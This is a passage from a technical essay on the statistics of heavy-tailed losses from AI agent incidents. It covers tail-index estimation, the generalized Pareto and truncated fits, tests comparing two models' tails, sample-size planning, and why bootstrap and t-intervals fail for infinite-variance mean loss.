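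Clauset and colleagues also give a much smaller number as a rule of thumb, at least 50 observations for a reliable estimate of the exponent, with an accuracy of about 1%. That 1% is the bias, which is the average error over repeated samples. A single estimate of the tail index from 50 exceedances has a random error of about 14%. The error is larger if the analyst chose the threshold from the same losses. Clauset and colleagues suggest measuring it by resampling the losses many times and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold.

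Another approach keeps a lower threshold and corrects the bias by estimating how quickly the distribution approaches a power law and subtracting the error this implies. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) develops such a correction for distributions that approach a power law slowly, where a Hill plot tends to slope throughout. In its example, a sample of 500, no stable range is apparent without knowing the true tail index. Such corrections must estimate the rate of approach from the same losses, so they are better suited to hundreds of exceedances than to dozens.

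### The generalized Pareto fit

The fixed investigation cost suggests a different remedy, which is to let the scale of the losses vary separately from α. The generalized Pareto distribution does this. It describes the excess, the part of a loss above the threshold, by

P(excess above y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale in dollars. An exact Pareto tail is the special case in which σ = ξu. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, introduced a method for inference about the upper tail under a condition that all common continuous distributions meet, and Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, worked out the properties of fitting this distribution to excesses by maximum likelihood.

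In the example with the $2,000 cost, each loss exceeds $3,000 by the same amount as it exceeded $1,000 before the cost was added, so the generalized Pareto distribution fits without bias at the lowest threshold. The fit can therefore use all 1,000 incidents, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 for α. The simpler estimator does not do as well at any threshold in the table above.

When the tail is Pareto, though, this flexibility makes the estimate less precise. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, prove that the variance of the estimated ξ approaches (1 + ξ)²/k. The Pareto estimator's variance is ξ²/k, which is smaller by a factor of (1 + α)², or 4.8 for model A and 6.25 for model B. An analyst who fits the generalized Pareto therefore needs about 480 exceedances from A and 625 from B to match the precision the Pareto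 estimator gets from 100. With only 100 from A, the 95% interval for α would typically run from about 0.84 to 2.1, instead of the Pareto estimator's 0.98 to 1.45.

The extra variance arises because the generalized Pareto has a separate scale parameter, σ. Under an exact Pareto distribution with the same threshold for both models, α determines the size of typical losses as well as how heavy the tail is, so A's slightly higher median loss is evidence of a lower α. In the generalized Pareto, the higher median could equally come from a larger σ. Only the size of the largest losses relative to typical ones can then distinguish the two explanations, and there are few large losses to estimate it from.

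Knowing σ exactly would restore less than half of the lost precision. According to Smith's results, as presented by Drees, Ferreira and de Haan, at model A's value of ξ the variance of the estimate is 3.36/k when σ is unknown and 2.44/k when it is known. The Pareto estimator achieves 0.69/k because it assumes a link between ξ and σ, so the scale of the losses also provides information about α.

Smith found that a new estimator of this kind often performs better than Hill's. Van Zyl reached the opposite practical conclusion for samples of a few thousand, because numerical fits of the generalized Pareto often failed to converge at some thresholds, while the Pareto calculation always produced an estimate. These findings can both be right because Smith's results describe large samples, where bias from a poor power-law fit outweighs random error, whereas random error outweighs that bias when there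 are few exceedances. In simulations from *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012) that used the 50, 100 or 250 largest values, Hill's estimator performed better for very heavy tails with an index close to 1, which is near the range of models A and B. Its total error was often small even when its bias was large, so its estimates can vary little and still be consistently wrong.

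Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to fewer than about 50 exceedances raises further problems. *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) notes that the likelihood sometimes has no local maximum, and *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) shows bias in samples of 20 to 50 even when the distribution is correct. Methods that match averages instead of maximizing the likelihood can do far worse, because the averages may not exist. For samples of 15 from a tail with an infinite mean, *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) reports a mean squared error of 1.4 for maximum likelihood and about 17,000 for a method based on weighted averages.

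For a few dozen agent losses, the Pareto estimator is therefore the more sensible default, provided the analyst first subtracts any known fixed cost. If nobody recorded the fixed cost separately, the analyst could use Aban and Meerschaert's version of Hill's estimator, which estimates an unknown shift from the data.

### A lognormal that looks like a power law

The formula for α̂ gives a number for any set of losses, whether or not they follow a power law. Rojo and Ott (2010) warn in *Testing for Tail Behavior Using Extreme Spacings* that Hill's estimator does not indicate when the tail is of another type.

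Suppose a model's losses, including the many below the recording level, are lognormal, with a median of $36 and a standard deviation of 2 for the natural logarithm. About 5% of the losses exceed $1,000. From those, the Pareto estimator gives a tail index of about 1.2, the same as for model A. But only one in 300,000 of the losses above $1,000 exceeds $1 million, compared with one in 4,000 for A.

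A lognormal has no fixed α, so the estimate of α rises with the threshold, whereas a fixed cost makes the estimate fall. At a threshold of $10,000, the estimate for this lognormal would be about 1.68. But only about 51 of 1,000 incidents would exceed that threshold, and the standard error would be 0.24, so the rise would be visible but not conclusive.

The likelihood-ratio test compares the two distributions directly. The analyst fits each one to the losses above the threshold and adds up the differences in log density:

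R = Σ [ln p_Pareto(Xᵢ) − ln p_lognormal(Xᵢ)].

A positive R is evidence for the Pareto and a negative R for the lognormal, but only if R is large compared with its expected random variation. Clauset and colleagues found that classifying simulated samples by the sign of R alone misclassified many moderate-sized samples. When they also required R to be statistically significant, errors fell to a few per thousand, because they then counted doubtful samples as undecided.

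For these two distributions, the test reduces to comparing the standard deviation of ln(X/u) with its mean. The two are equal under a power law, because ln(X/u) is then exponential. Under a lognormal the standard deviation is smaller, and in this example it is 89% of the mean. Detecting that difference takes about 420 exceedances, or 4.2 million tasks at model A's frequency. A lognormal with a standard deviation of 3 would be closer to a power law and take roughly 1,600 exceedances. For the ten invented losses, the standard deviation is 0.87 and the mean is 0.84, which fits a power law well. It also fits the lognormal, because the ratio of the two has a standard error of about a third.

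If losses follow a power law above the threshold, the test also cannot exclude every lognormal, however much data there is, because a lognormal with a large enough spread can match a power law there as closely as one likes. An analyst can at most exclude lognormals with a plausible spread. If losses are lognormal, however, enough data can reject a power law.

Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, including deaths in terrorist attacks and customers affected by blackouts. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but the researchers could rule out a lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, which a power law did not fit either. In their simulations with 100 observations or fewer, lognormal and even exponential samples typically passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law. Rojo and Ott cite Heyde and Kou's finding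 that distinguishing power-law from exponential tails can take tens of thousands of observations, or even hundreds of thousands. The number needed depends on which two distributions are being compared, but a record of 50 agent incidents is smaller than any of these samples.

### When losses have a ceiling

An insurance contract can cap losses, and a spending limit can do the same for an agent. A power law may then describe losses well up to the cap and fail completely above it. Near the cap the tail bends downward, and the missing large losses raise the ordinary estimator's value for α.

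If a limit rules out losses above $50,000 and model A is otherwise unchanged, the estimated tail index at a $1,000 threshold rises only from 1.2 to 1.25. At a $10,000 threshold it rises to 1.78, which would make A look lighter-tailed than B. Following the usual advice to raise the threshold until the power law fits makes this error worse.

The truncated Pareto distribution allows for a ceiling T. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues (2014), in *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions*, build on a maximum likelihood estimator for it that Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska derived in 2006. The estimate is the α that solves

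average of ln(Xᵢ/u) = 1/α − ln(T/u) / ((T/u)^α − 1),

with the largest observed loss standing in for T if nobody knows the ceiling. The second term on the right is the correction, and it vanishes as T grows. With a known ceiling of $50,000, matching the precision of an uncapped sample takes about 26% more exceedances at the $1,000 threshold and 3.8 times as many at $10,000.

This formula assumes that losses above the ceiling are never recorded. Some limits instead stop a loss partway, which leaves a cluster of recorded losses at exactly the limit. In that case the estimate is the number of losses below the limit divided by the sum of the logarithms of all the losses, including those at the limit.

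Detecting an unknown ceiling is harder than correcting for a known one. Even if α were known, by the rule of three model A would need about 330 incidents before the absence of losses above $50,000 became surprising, and about 12,000 for a ceiling of $1 million. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, provide a plot and a formal test for truncation. But *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) lists the power of its own truncation tests, and the sample sizes they require, as open questions. The estimators in *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (2016) work with or without a ceiling, but again only when k is large enough.

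Tails often fall off faster than a power law at the largest values. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a gradual cutoff fitted clearly better than a pure one in almost a dozen of the 24 data sets, including forest fires and earthquakes. For an agent deployment, written limits on spending and access are probably better evidence of a ceiling on losses than the losses themselves.

### Rounded and guessed amounts

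The formulas so far treat each loss as an exact number, but incident reports often give "about $5,000" or "at least a million". Rounding distorts the estimate most near the threshold, where many losses fall on the same value. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and the formula for continuous data gave an estimate of 3.46. Losses rounded to the nearest thousand, with a threshold of $1,000, have much the same problem.

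A simple fix is to subtract half a rounding unit from u in the formula. Clauset and colleagues found that this reduces the error to about 1% when the threshold is at least six units, whereas the unadjusted formula needs a threshold of about 100 units. With losses rounded to the nearest $1,000, the adjusted formula would work for thresholds of $6,000 or more, and a $6,000 threshold would keep about 12% of model A's incidents.

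Guesses matter most for the largest losses, which are often the hardest to value, as with the lost reservations at PocketOS. If the $18,000 loss among the ten invented ones were a guess at something between $10,000 and $50,000, α̂ could be anywhere from 1.29 to 1.07, and the mean severity from about $4,500 to $16,000. In a long record, errors of similar percentages at every loss size have little effect on α̂. A tendency to exaggerate only the biggest losses does not average out, and it makes the tail look heavier.

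Recording a loss as a range is often more honest than giving an exact figure. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) adapts the methods of Clauset and colleagues to such data by using the probability that a loss falls within each range. If the record shows only the power of ten for each loss (thousands, tens of thousands and so on), estimating model A's α takes about 1.8 times as many exceedances as it would with exact amounts. Placing every loss in the right power of ten therefore gives a more precise estimate than having exact figures for fewer than half of them.

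## Testing whether the newer model's tail is lighter

If the estimated α is 1.5 for a newer model and 1.2 for an older one, the gap could reflect a lighter tail or just estimation error. A two-sample test helps distinguish them.

### The ratio of the two estimates

Suppose both models' losses follow exact power laws above the same threshold, with k_A exceedances from the older model and k_B from the newer one. For each model, 2kα/α̂ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Dividing each of these quantities by its degrees of freedom, and then A's result by B's, gives an F distribution:

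(α̂_B/α̂_A) × (α_A/α_B) follows an F distribution with 2k_A and 2k_B degrees of freedom.

If the two models have the same α, the second factor is 1, so the ratio of the estimates follows the F distribution whatever the shared α is. B's tail is significantly lighter than A's if α̂_B/α̂_A is above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

For the ten invented losses, the logarithms of loss over threshold added up to 8.36. Suppose ten incidents from a newer model give a sum of 6.68. The estimated tail exponents are then 1.20 and 1.50, a ratio of 1.25. With 20 and 20 degrees of freedom, the ratio has to exceed 2.12 to be significant. Two identical models would produce a ratio of 1.25 or more in about 31% of such comparisons.

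To plan a sample size, it is easier to work with logarithms. The variance of ln α̂ is about 1/k, so the logarithm of the ratio has a variance of about 1/k_A + 1/k_B. With k exceedances from each model, its standard error is √(2/k). The true difference, ln(α_B/α_A), has to be 2.49 standard errors, and solving for k gives

k = 12.4/(ln(α_B/α_A))².

The table applies this to newer models that have the same frequency as A.

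| α of the newer model (A has 1.2) | Expected loss per task (A: $0.60) | Exceedances per model | Tasks per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $0.43 | 1,930 | 19 million |
| 1.4 | $0.35 | 520 | 5.2 million |
| 1.5 (model B) | $0.30 | 250 | 2.5 million |
| 2.0 | $0.20 | 47 | 470,000 |

If the tail index rose from 1.2 to 1.3, expected loss would fall by more than a quarter, but detecting the change would take 19 million tasks from each model.

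Model B needs 2.5 million, compared with about 400 million for a count of million-dollar losses. The number is smaller because the test assumes that one power law covers every loss above $1,000. The largest of model A's 250 losses would typically be a little over $100,000, and there is only a 6% chance that any of them exceeds $1 million. If the record showed every loss above $10,000 only as "more than $10,000", the test would need only 5% more exceedances. The test therefore mainly compares how losses are spread between $1,000 and $10,000, and a conclusion about million-dollar losses is an extrapolation.

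### Significant results from small samples

The next table shows what happens when an analyst compares models A and B, whose true ratio is 1.25, with fewer exceedances than the formula requires.

| Exceedances per model | Tasks per model | Power | Ratio needed for significance | Typical ratio when significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200,000 | 17% | 1.69 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 30% | 1.39 | 1.6 |
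| 100 | 1 million | 47% | 1.26 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 2.5 million | 80% | 1.16 | 1.3 |

With 20 exceedances each, the estimated ratio must exceed 1.69 to be significant (1.68 by the bell-curve approximation), so every significant result overstates the true ratio of 1.25. The typical significant estimate is about 2. Errors in both models' α̂ contribute to the overstatement. In a typical significant result, α̂ is a little below 1 for A and about 1.9 for B, which wrongly suggests that A has an infinite mean severity and that B almost has a finite variance.

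About a quarter of such comparisons would wrongly show B with the heavier tail. If developers published only the significant comparisons, readers would see a series of large improvements, all exaggerated. Reporting an interval for the ratio partly guards against this. Even with 250 exceedances from each model, an estimated ratio of 1.25 has a 95% interval from about 1.05 to 1.49, which is enough to conclude that B's tail is lighter but not by how much.

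### Unequal numbers of incidents

In practice the two records are rarely the same size. For models A and B, 80% power requires 1/k_A + 1/k_B to be no more than 1/124. If A's record is so long that its error is negligible, B needs only 124 exceedances, instead of the 250 it needs when the records are equal in size. But if the firm retired A after 124 exceedances or fewer, the test cannot reach 80% power however much data B produces. With 150 exceedances from A, B would need about 720, which would take 7.2 million tasks to collect.

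A newer model that causes fewer incidents also takes longer to test. Suppose B has an α of 1.5 and causes 80% fewer incidents than A. If both models run the same number of tasks, the comparison needs about 745 incidents from A and 149 from B. That takes 7.5 million tasks per model, three times as many as before.

The wait matters most when the tail has become heavier. In the earlier example, the successor to model A has 80% fewer incidents but an α of about 1.03, so its expected loss is unchanged. Detecting the drop in incidents would take roughly 150,000 tasks per model, but detecting the heavier tail with the corresponding one-sided test would take about 17 million.

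### When the exact power law fails

If the power law holds only for the largest tenth of incidents, the test can use only those. It still needs about 250 of them per model, so each model has to run ten times as many tasks, or 25 million. Using the same dollar threshold for both models can raise that number further, because the lighter-tailed model has fewer losses above the threshold. At a threshold of $10,000, the test needs 372 exceedances from A and 186 from B, which takes 59 million tasks per model.

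Fitting generalized Pareto distributions instead allows the scale of the losses to differ between the models. The test then compares the two estimates of ξ, whose true values are 0.83 for A and 0.67 for B. These estimates have a larger variance, so detecting the difference takes about 1,370 exceedances per model, or 13.7 million tasks.

Assuming exact Pareto tails avoids that problem but can lead to a confident error. Suppose the newer model is identical to A, but the firm starts adding $2,000 of staff time to every recorded loss on the day it switches models. Above $3,000, the estimated tail index is 1.2 for the old records and 2.31 for the new ones. Fewer than 30 losses above $3,000 from each model would be enough to give the test an 80% chance of wrongly finding a lighter tail.

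A uniform reduction in losses can also make the tail look lighter. If losses follow the lognormal with a median of $36 and the newer model halves them all, the fitted α above $1,000 rises from 1.20 to 1.34. If the older model caused 250 incidents above $1,000, the newer one would cause about 115 over the same number of tasks, and a comparison of the two samples would find a lighter tail in more than a fifth of cases.

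Under a true power law, a change of scale doesn't distort the tail estimate if the estimator is built properly. In *Time-Varying Tails*, Li and Peng (2026) simulated 9,000 independent values with a constant ξ of 0.25 and doubled the scale for a tenth of the period. One estimator used a separate threshold for each date and divided by the expected number of exceedances. Its estimate fell to 0.15, as if α had risen from 4 to almost 7. Their own estimator, which applies one threshold to all the data in a time window and divides by the actual number of exceedances, was never off by more than 0.03. The equivalent for two agent models is to use the same dollar threshold for both and divide by each model's actual number of exceedances.

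### Hoga's test and group comparisons

The F distribution also depends on incidents being independent of one another. Hoga proposed a test in *Detecting tail risk differences in multivariate time series* (2018) that tolerates some dependence over time. Let D(t) be the difference between the two models' estimates of ξ when the analyst uses only the first fraction t of each record. The statistic is

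T = D(1)² / ∫ t² [D(t) − D(1)]² dt, with t running from 0.2 to 1.

The numerator of T is the squared difference calculated from the full records. The denominator measures how much that difference varied as the records grew. Clustered incidents make the estimates vary more, which raises the denominator and makes a significant result harder to reach, so the analyst does not have to estimate the effect of clustering separately. T must exceed 55.44 to be significant at the 5% level.

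*Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes Under General Conditions* (Leimenstoll and Schienle, 2026) used this test as a preliminary step in studying whether extremes in one series cause extremes in another, such as heavy rain and train delays. The paper's main method works best when the two tails differ in a particular direction. The paper also tried a simpler test for independent data, which divides the difference between the two estimates of ξ by its standard error. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated pairs in which each test found a difference. The two series in each pair were unrelated and had 10,000 values each, of which the tests used the largest 500. Both tests were two-sided.

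| True tail indices | Hoga's test | Simpler test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 3 and 3 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 4 and 4 | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 2 and 3 | 89% | 99% |
| 3 and 4 | about 50% | 70% |
| 2 and 4 | 99% | 100% |

When the tail indices are equal, both tests wrongly find a difference less often than their stated rate of 5%. When the indices differ, Hoga's test detects the difference only as often as the simpler test would with a third to a half fewer exceedances.

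The 70% power for indices of 3 and 4 is more worrying, because it would be about 99% with exact power laws. Leimenstoll and Schienle drew their data from Student's t distributions, which follow a power law only far out in the tail. Among the largest 5% of values, the two distributions still resemble each other more than their indices suggest. The true ratio of the indices is 1.33, but the simpler test performs about as well as it would for exact power laws with a ratio of 1.17. Sample sizes from the formula are therefore close to a best case.

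False positives also became more common when Leimenstoll and Schienle added a shared, lighter-tailed component to both series in different proportions. The tail indices remained equal, but Hoga's test found a difference in 13–14% of pairs and the simpler test in 15–18%. An agent's losses can have the same structure, with staff time, refunds and legal costs making up different shares for different models.

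Another way to handle dependence is to split each model's record into a few groups, estimate α in each group, and apply an ordinary t-test to the group estimates. *Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (Ibragimov, Kattuman and Skrobotov, 2021) describes this method for comparing inequality between regions or countries. Comparing inequality is close to comparing tails, because the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 1/(2α − 1) for a Pareto distribution. The Gini coefficient is 0.71 for model A's losses and 0.50 for model B's.

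The group estimates must be unbiased, roughly independent of each other, and either bell-shaped or a mixture of bell curves with different spreads. Their variances can differ, and incidents within a group can depend on one another. Forming groups from whole months or whole customers therefore makes sense, so that one faulty tool affects a single group. With four groups per model, an ordinary t-test needs roughly 30% more exceedances than the F test, which seems reasonable where incidents are likely to cluster.

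### Changes at an unknown date

These tests require the analyst to know which model caused each incident. An insurer may not know when a client switched models, but it could look for a change somewhere in a single record. *Test for tail index change in stationary time series* (Kim and Lee, 2009) provides a test for this. It takes the k largest losses in the whole record, counts them in order of date, and compares the running total with what an even spread over time would give. The test finds a change if the largest gap, divided by √k, exceeds 1.35. With k = 100, the running total must be at least 14 above or below the even-spread value at some date.

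In simulations with no change, the test usually gave false alarms in 3–4% of samples. Kim and Lee also measured its power when the tail index fell from 3 to 1. With 1,000 values and k = 10, the power was 6% for a change a quarter of the way through, 44% for one at the midpoint and 93% for one at the three-quarter point. With k = 50, the three figures were 71%, 99% and 95%.

The statistic is the same when the record is reversed, so these figures also approximate the power to detect a change to a lighter tail, with early and late swapped. The hardest case is a lighter-tailed model that appears only in the last quarter of the record, which is the usual situation soon after a release. An even spread would put a quarter of the exceedances in that period. With k = 10, having none there is a shortfall of only 2.5, well below the 4.3 needed for significance. Having none can be significant only when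 k is at least 30.

The simulated change, a factor of three, was also very large. On the logarithmic scale, it is about five times the difference between models A and B, so by the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 24 times as many exceedances. The test only counts large losses, so it can also give a significant result when all losses grow or shrink by the same factor and α stays the same.

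Plotting the estimate over time, a common alternative, can be misleading. Li and Peng calculated a rolling estimate of ξ for daily losses on the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2026, using the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.78 and stayed high or low for years at a time. Successive windows share most of their data, so such long swings appear even when ξ is constant. Li and Peng's own estimator varied only between 0.22 and 0.42, and their test did not reject a constant ξ (p = 0.22). The test did reject a constant ξ after they filtered out changes in volatility, which had caused large losses to cluster. The result can also depend on the length of the record. Li and Peng cite earlier work by de Haan and Zhou that rejected a constant ξ over 1963–2012 but could not detect the trend in 1988–2012 alone.

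### Repeated looks during a rollout

A firm that rolls out a new model is unlikely to wait for 250 incidents before looking at the data. If it applies the 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly finding an improvement rises to about 13%. With ten tests, it is about 17%. These false results also tend to come early, when only an exaggerated ratio can be significant.

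The firm can look repeatedly and keep the overall error at 5% if it sets a stricter standard for the early looks. One such rule for five looks requires a difference of 3.9 standard errors at the first look, 2.8 at the second, and 2.3, 2.0 and 1.75 at the remaining three. If the firm looks after every 50 incidents from each model, the estimated ratio has to exceed about 2.2 at the first look and 1.17 at the last, compared with 1.16 for a single test. Keeping 80% power takes only a few percent more incidents than a single test would. The firm has to choose the rule before the rollout, because the thresholds depend on the number and timing of the looks.

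Looking at every possible date instead of one lowers the test's power because the confidence band has to be wider. Li and Peng's 90% band for the whole S&P 500 period extends 3.68 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.645 for a single date's interval. Part of the extra width allows for the small number of exceedances behind each estimate, about 20, and the rest allows for the number of dates.

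A firm should need less evidence to act on signs of harm than to conclude that the newer model's tail is lighter. It may reasonably withdraw a model after one very large loss, long before any test of α is significant. But because the record then stops at a large loss, an estimate from it will tend to make the model's tail look heavier than it is.

### Have large wars become rarer?

Researchers who study war face the same problem with a much older record. Few large wars have begun since the Second World War, and scholars disagree over whether this "long peace" reflects a real change. Clauset looked for such a change in data on 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The alternative, proposed by the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, is that wars begin at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a fixed power law.

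A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the delays between wars were consistent with a constant rate. The sizes of the largest 51 wars were consistent with the power law already described. But comparing tail indices before and after some date would have had very little power. Even if the 51 wars split evenly between the two periods, α would have to double for the F test to have 80% power.

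Clauset instead counted large wars, defined as the quarter with the most battle deaths (at least 26,625 each). Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of these began between 1914 and 1939. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To find out how unusual this is, Clauset simulated histories that kept the starting year of every war but drew each war's size at random from the 95 recorded sizes. Any lull in these histories is due to chance, because the sizes come from the same distribution throughout. The probability that a history contained a stretch of 64 years or more with at most five large wars was 0.622, and the probability that it contained a burst as violent as 1914–1939 was about 0.11.

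The 0.622 is high partly because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, which is the right calculation for a pattern noticed afterward. If someone had chosen 1940 as the dividing line in advance, the count test for two rates would apply. Each of the 24 large wars would have a 64-in-181 chance of falling in the later period, and the probability that five or fewer fell there would be about 10%. That is still not significant, but it is much lower than 62%. An analyst comparing two agent models knows the release date beforehand and can use this more powerful test.

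Clauset also estimated how long the postwar lull in large wars would have to last to become statistically significant. He simulated future wars at the historical rate and assumed that large ones continued at the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years. The lull took about another 100 years to become significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

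Clauset concludes from the record that there may have been a change since the war, but not a dramatic one. Ruling out a dramatic change seems too strong, because a test with a dividing date chosen in advance and 24 large wars in total would detect a halving of the rate of large wars only about 40% of the time. He acknowledges that the small sample lowers the power of any test, and that research on what prevents wars provides substantial separate evidence for a trend toward peace. He also raises the possibility that wars became rarer among European powers and more common elsewhere, which would leave the global total unchanged. A newer agent could similarly improve in one kind of work and get worse in another.

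The comparison also depends on how exposure is measured. Clauset counts wars for the world as a whole. Dividing by the number of pairs of countries, which grows roughly with the square of the number of countries, would create an apparent decline even if wars worldwide were as frequent as before. Tasks are a better measure of exposure for agents, but only if a task involves about the same opportunity for loss under both models.

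### Pooling incidents across generations

Clauset considered adding civil wars to his data, since they are about three times as numerous, but decided against it because they have different causes and relatively few of them are large. An analyst with too few agent incidents could similarly add incidents from earlier model generations.

Full pooling assumes that several generations have the same α and combines their exceedances. According to *High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024), applied studies often assume equal indices across many variables without testing this rigorously. The classical Wald test checks for equality by measuring how far apart the separate estimates are relative to their errors. This check is weak with 100 exceedances per generation, since a two-sample test then has only 47% power to distinguish an α of 1.2 from one of 1.5.

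Pooling older generations that don't share the same tail index can give a new model credit for its predecessor's improvement. Suppose three older generations have true indices of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5, the newest has an index of 1.5, and each of the four has 100 exceedances. The pooled estimate for the older three would be about 1.29. A one-sided test against it would find a lighter tail more than a third of the time, even though the newest generation has the same index as the one it replaces.

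Partial pooling is a compromise. It assumes that the generations' indices differ but scatter around a common value, and it moves each estimate toward that value, further when the generation has few incidents. If ln α varies between generations with a standard deviation τ, the weight on a generation's own estimate is

τ²/(τ² + 1/k).

Suppose τ is 0.1, so that α typically differs by about 10% between generations, the earlier generations have a well-established α of 1.2, and model B's true α is 1.5. With 25 exceedances, B's own data get a weight of 20%, so its partially pooled estimate would average about 1.25. For a new model that differs from its predecessors by a typical amount, pooling reduces the error from about 20% to about 9%. But it also makes an unusually large improvement much harder to detect. An ordinary test of B's 25 exceedances against the known 1.2 has 30% power. Requiring a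 95% probability, under the pooled model, that B's α is above 1.2 lowers the power to less than 1%.

The power lost to partial pooling shrinks as incidents accumulate. To reach 80% power, B needs about 170 exceedances with partial pooling and 124 without it. The result also depends heavily on τ. If τ is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the weight on B's own 25 exceedances rises from 20% to 69%, and its estimate averages 1.40. Data from four or five earlier generations with 25 incidents each could not show which value of τ is right, because each generation's estimate has a random error of about 20%.

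If α rises steadily from one generation to the next, fitting a trend uses the older records without assuming that they are all alike. For five generations whose α rises in equal proportional steps from 1.2 to 1.5, a test of the trend needs about 200 exceedances from each generation, compared with 250 each if the analyst uses only the first and last. The trend test therefore needs a fifth fewer incidents from the newest model, but it requires comparable records from all five generations.

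## Confidence intervals on expected loss per task

A test of α shows whether large losses have become rarer relative to small ones, but a firm or insurer that pays for the losses usually wants to know the expected loss per task, with a margin of error. The obvious estimate is the total recorded loss divided by the number of tasks. A hundred incidents are enough to estimate how often incidents occur to within about 10%, but the average loss per incident is much harder to estimate for models A and B because their losses have infinite variance.

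### How slowly the average converges

Among n incidents, about one should exceed u·n^(1/α), so the largest loss is usually near that size. Dividing by n gives its contribution to the average, about u·n^(1/α − 1). When α is between 1 and 2, most of the error in the average depends on how many losses of about this size happen to occur, so the error shrinks at the same rate as that contribution. Formally, the error multiplied by n^(1 − 1/α) approaches a fixed distribution called a stable law (Romano and Wolf, 1999, *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*).

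With a finite variance, the error in the estimated mean loss shrinks as n^(−1/2), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times the data. For model B, the exponent is −1/3, and the same reduction takes 1,000 times the data. For model A, it is −1/6, and the reduction takes a million times the data.

The errors are also lopsided, because an average that misses the rare large losses is somewhat too low, while one that includes a very large loss is far too high. For losses like these, the stable law has probability 1/α below the true mean, so in large samples about 83% of averages underestimate A's mean severity and about 67% underestimate B's. The table shows the median average across records of each length.

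| Incidents | Tasks | Median average for A (true mean $6,000) | Median average for B (true mean $3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | $4,000 | $2,700 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | $4,600 | $2,860 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | $5,100 | $2,940 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | $5,600 | $2,990 |

The shortfall arises because most records of 100 incidents from A contain no loss above $100,000. Each incident has a 0.4% chance of costing more than that, so 67% of records contain no such loss. Losses above $100,000 account for 40% of A's mean severity, so the average loss in those records is about $3,600. The next incident would have to cost about $243,000 to bring the average up to $6,000.

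A model's average loss therefore tends to look low until its first very large loss, and the effect is stronger when the record is short. Suppose model A has 10,000 incidents on record and an identical successor has 100. Their typical average losses would be $5,100 and $4,000, so the successor would appear to reduce losses by more than a fifth even though the models are identical.

### The usual interval and the bootstrap

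The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus about two standard errors. If the $18,000 loss came last among the ten invented losses from earlier, the average after nine incidents would be $2,100, with an interval from about $1,100 to $3,100. The tenth incident would raise the average to $3,700 and widen the interval, which would then run from about zero to $7,400. Before a large loss occurs, the average and the standard error are both too small, so the interval tends to be narrowest when the average is furthest below the true expected loss.

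Taking logarithms helped in estimating α, but it doesn't solve this problem. Müller (2020) points out in *A More Robust t-Test* that there is no robust way to convert an interval for the mean of the logarithms into an interval for the mean itself.

The bootstrap replaces the standard-error formula with resampling. The analyst draws n losses at random from the record, with replacement, and averages them, then repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the averages as the margin of error. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that this can fail when the variance is infinite. As the record grows, the distribution of the resampled averages approaches a random limit rather than a fixed one, so two long records from the same model can give differently shaped distributions.

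The ten losses show why. The $18,000 loss is missing from 35% of resamples, appears once in 39% and twice in 19%. The resampled averages therefore cluster around $2,100, $3,700 and $5,300, and these values depend almost entirely on the size of that one loss. Resamples also can't contain a loss larger than the largest on record.

Knight (1989) gave a different proof in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a very mild form of the bootstrap needs a finite variance to work reliably as the record grows. A longer record therefore does not make the bootstrap reliable for A or B.

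Athreya's result applies to resamples as large as the record. Smaller resamples can work, and Romano and Wolf cite a proposal to draw 65 losses at a time from a record of 100. The bootstrap also remains valid when the variance is finite, but Müller proves that for a power-law tail with α between 2 and 3, its error shrinks no faster than that of the ordinary t-test.

### What Bahadur and Savage ruled out

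Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no method, including the bootstrap, can give a useful confidence interval for a mean if the only assumption is that the mean exists. For losses, which cannot be negative, the problem is the upper limit. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, states that no finite sample gives a nontrivial upper confidence bound in this case without further restrictions.

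Suppose a model is identical to B except that one incident in a million costs an extra $10 billion, a mixture of the kind Perrier uses for rare catastrophes. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 99.9% chance of containing no such loss, and it then looks exactly like a record from B. But the extra loss adds $10,000 to mean severity, which raises the expected loss from $0.30 to $1.30 per task. A method that is right 95% of the time for this model must give an upper limit above $1.30 for 95% of the model's records. It must therefore do the same for almost 95% of B's records, because records from the two models are nearly always indistinguishable.

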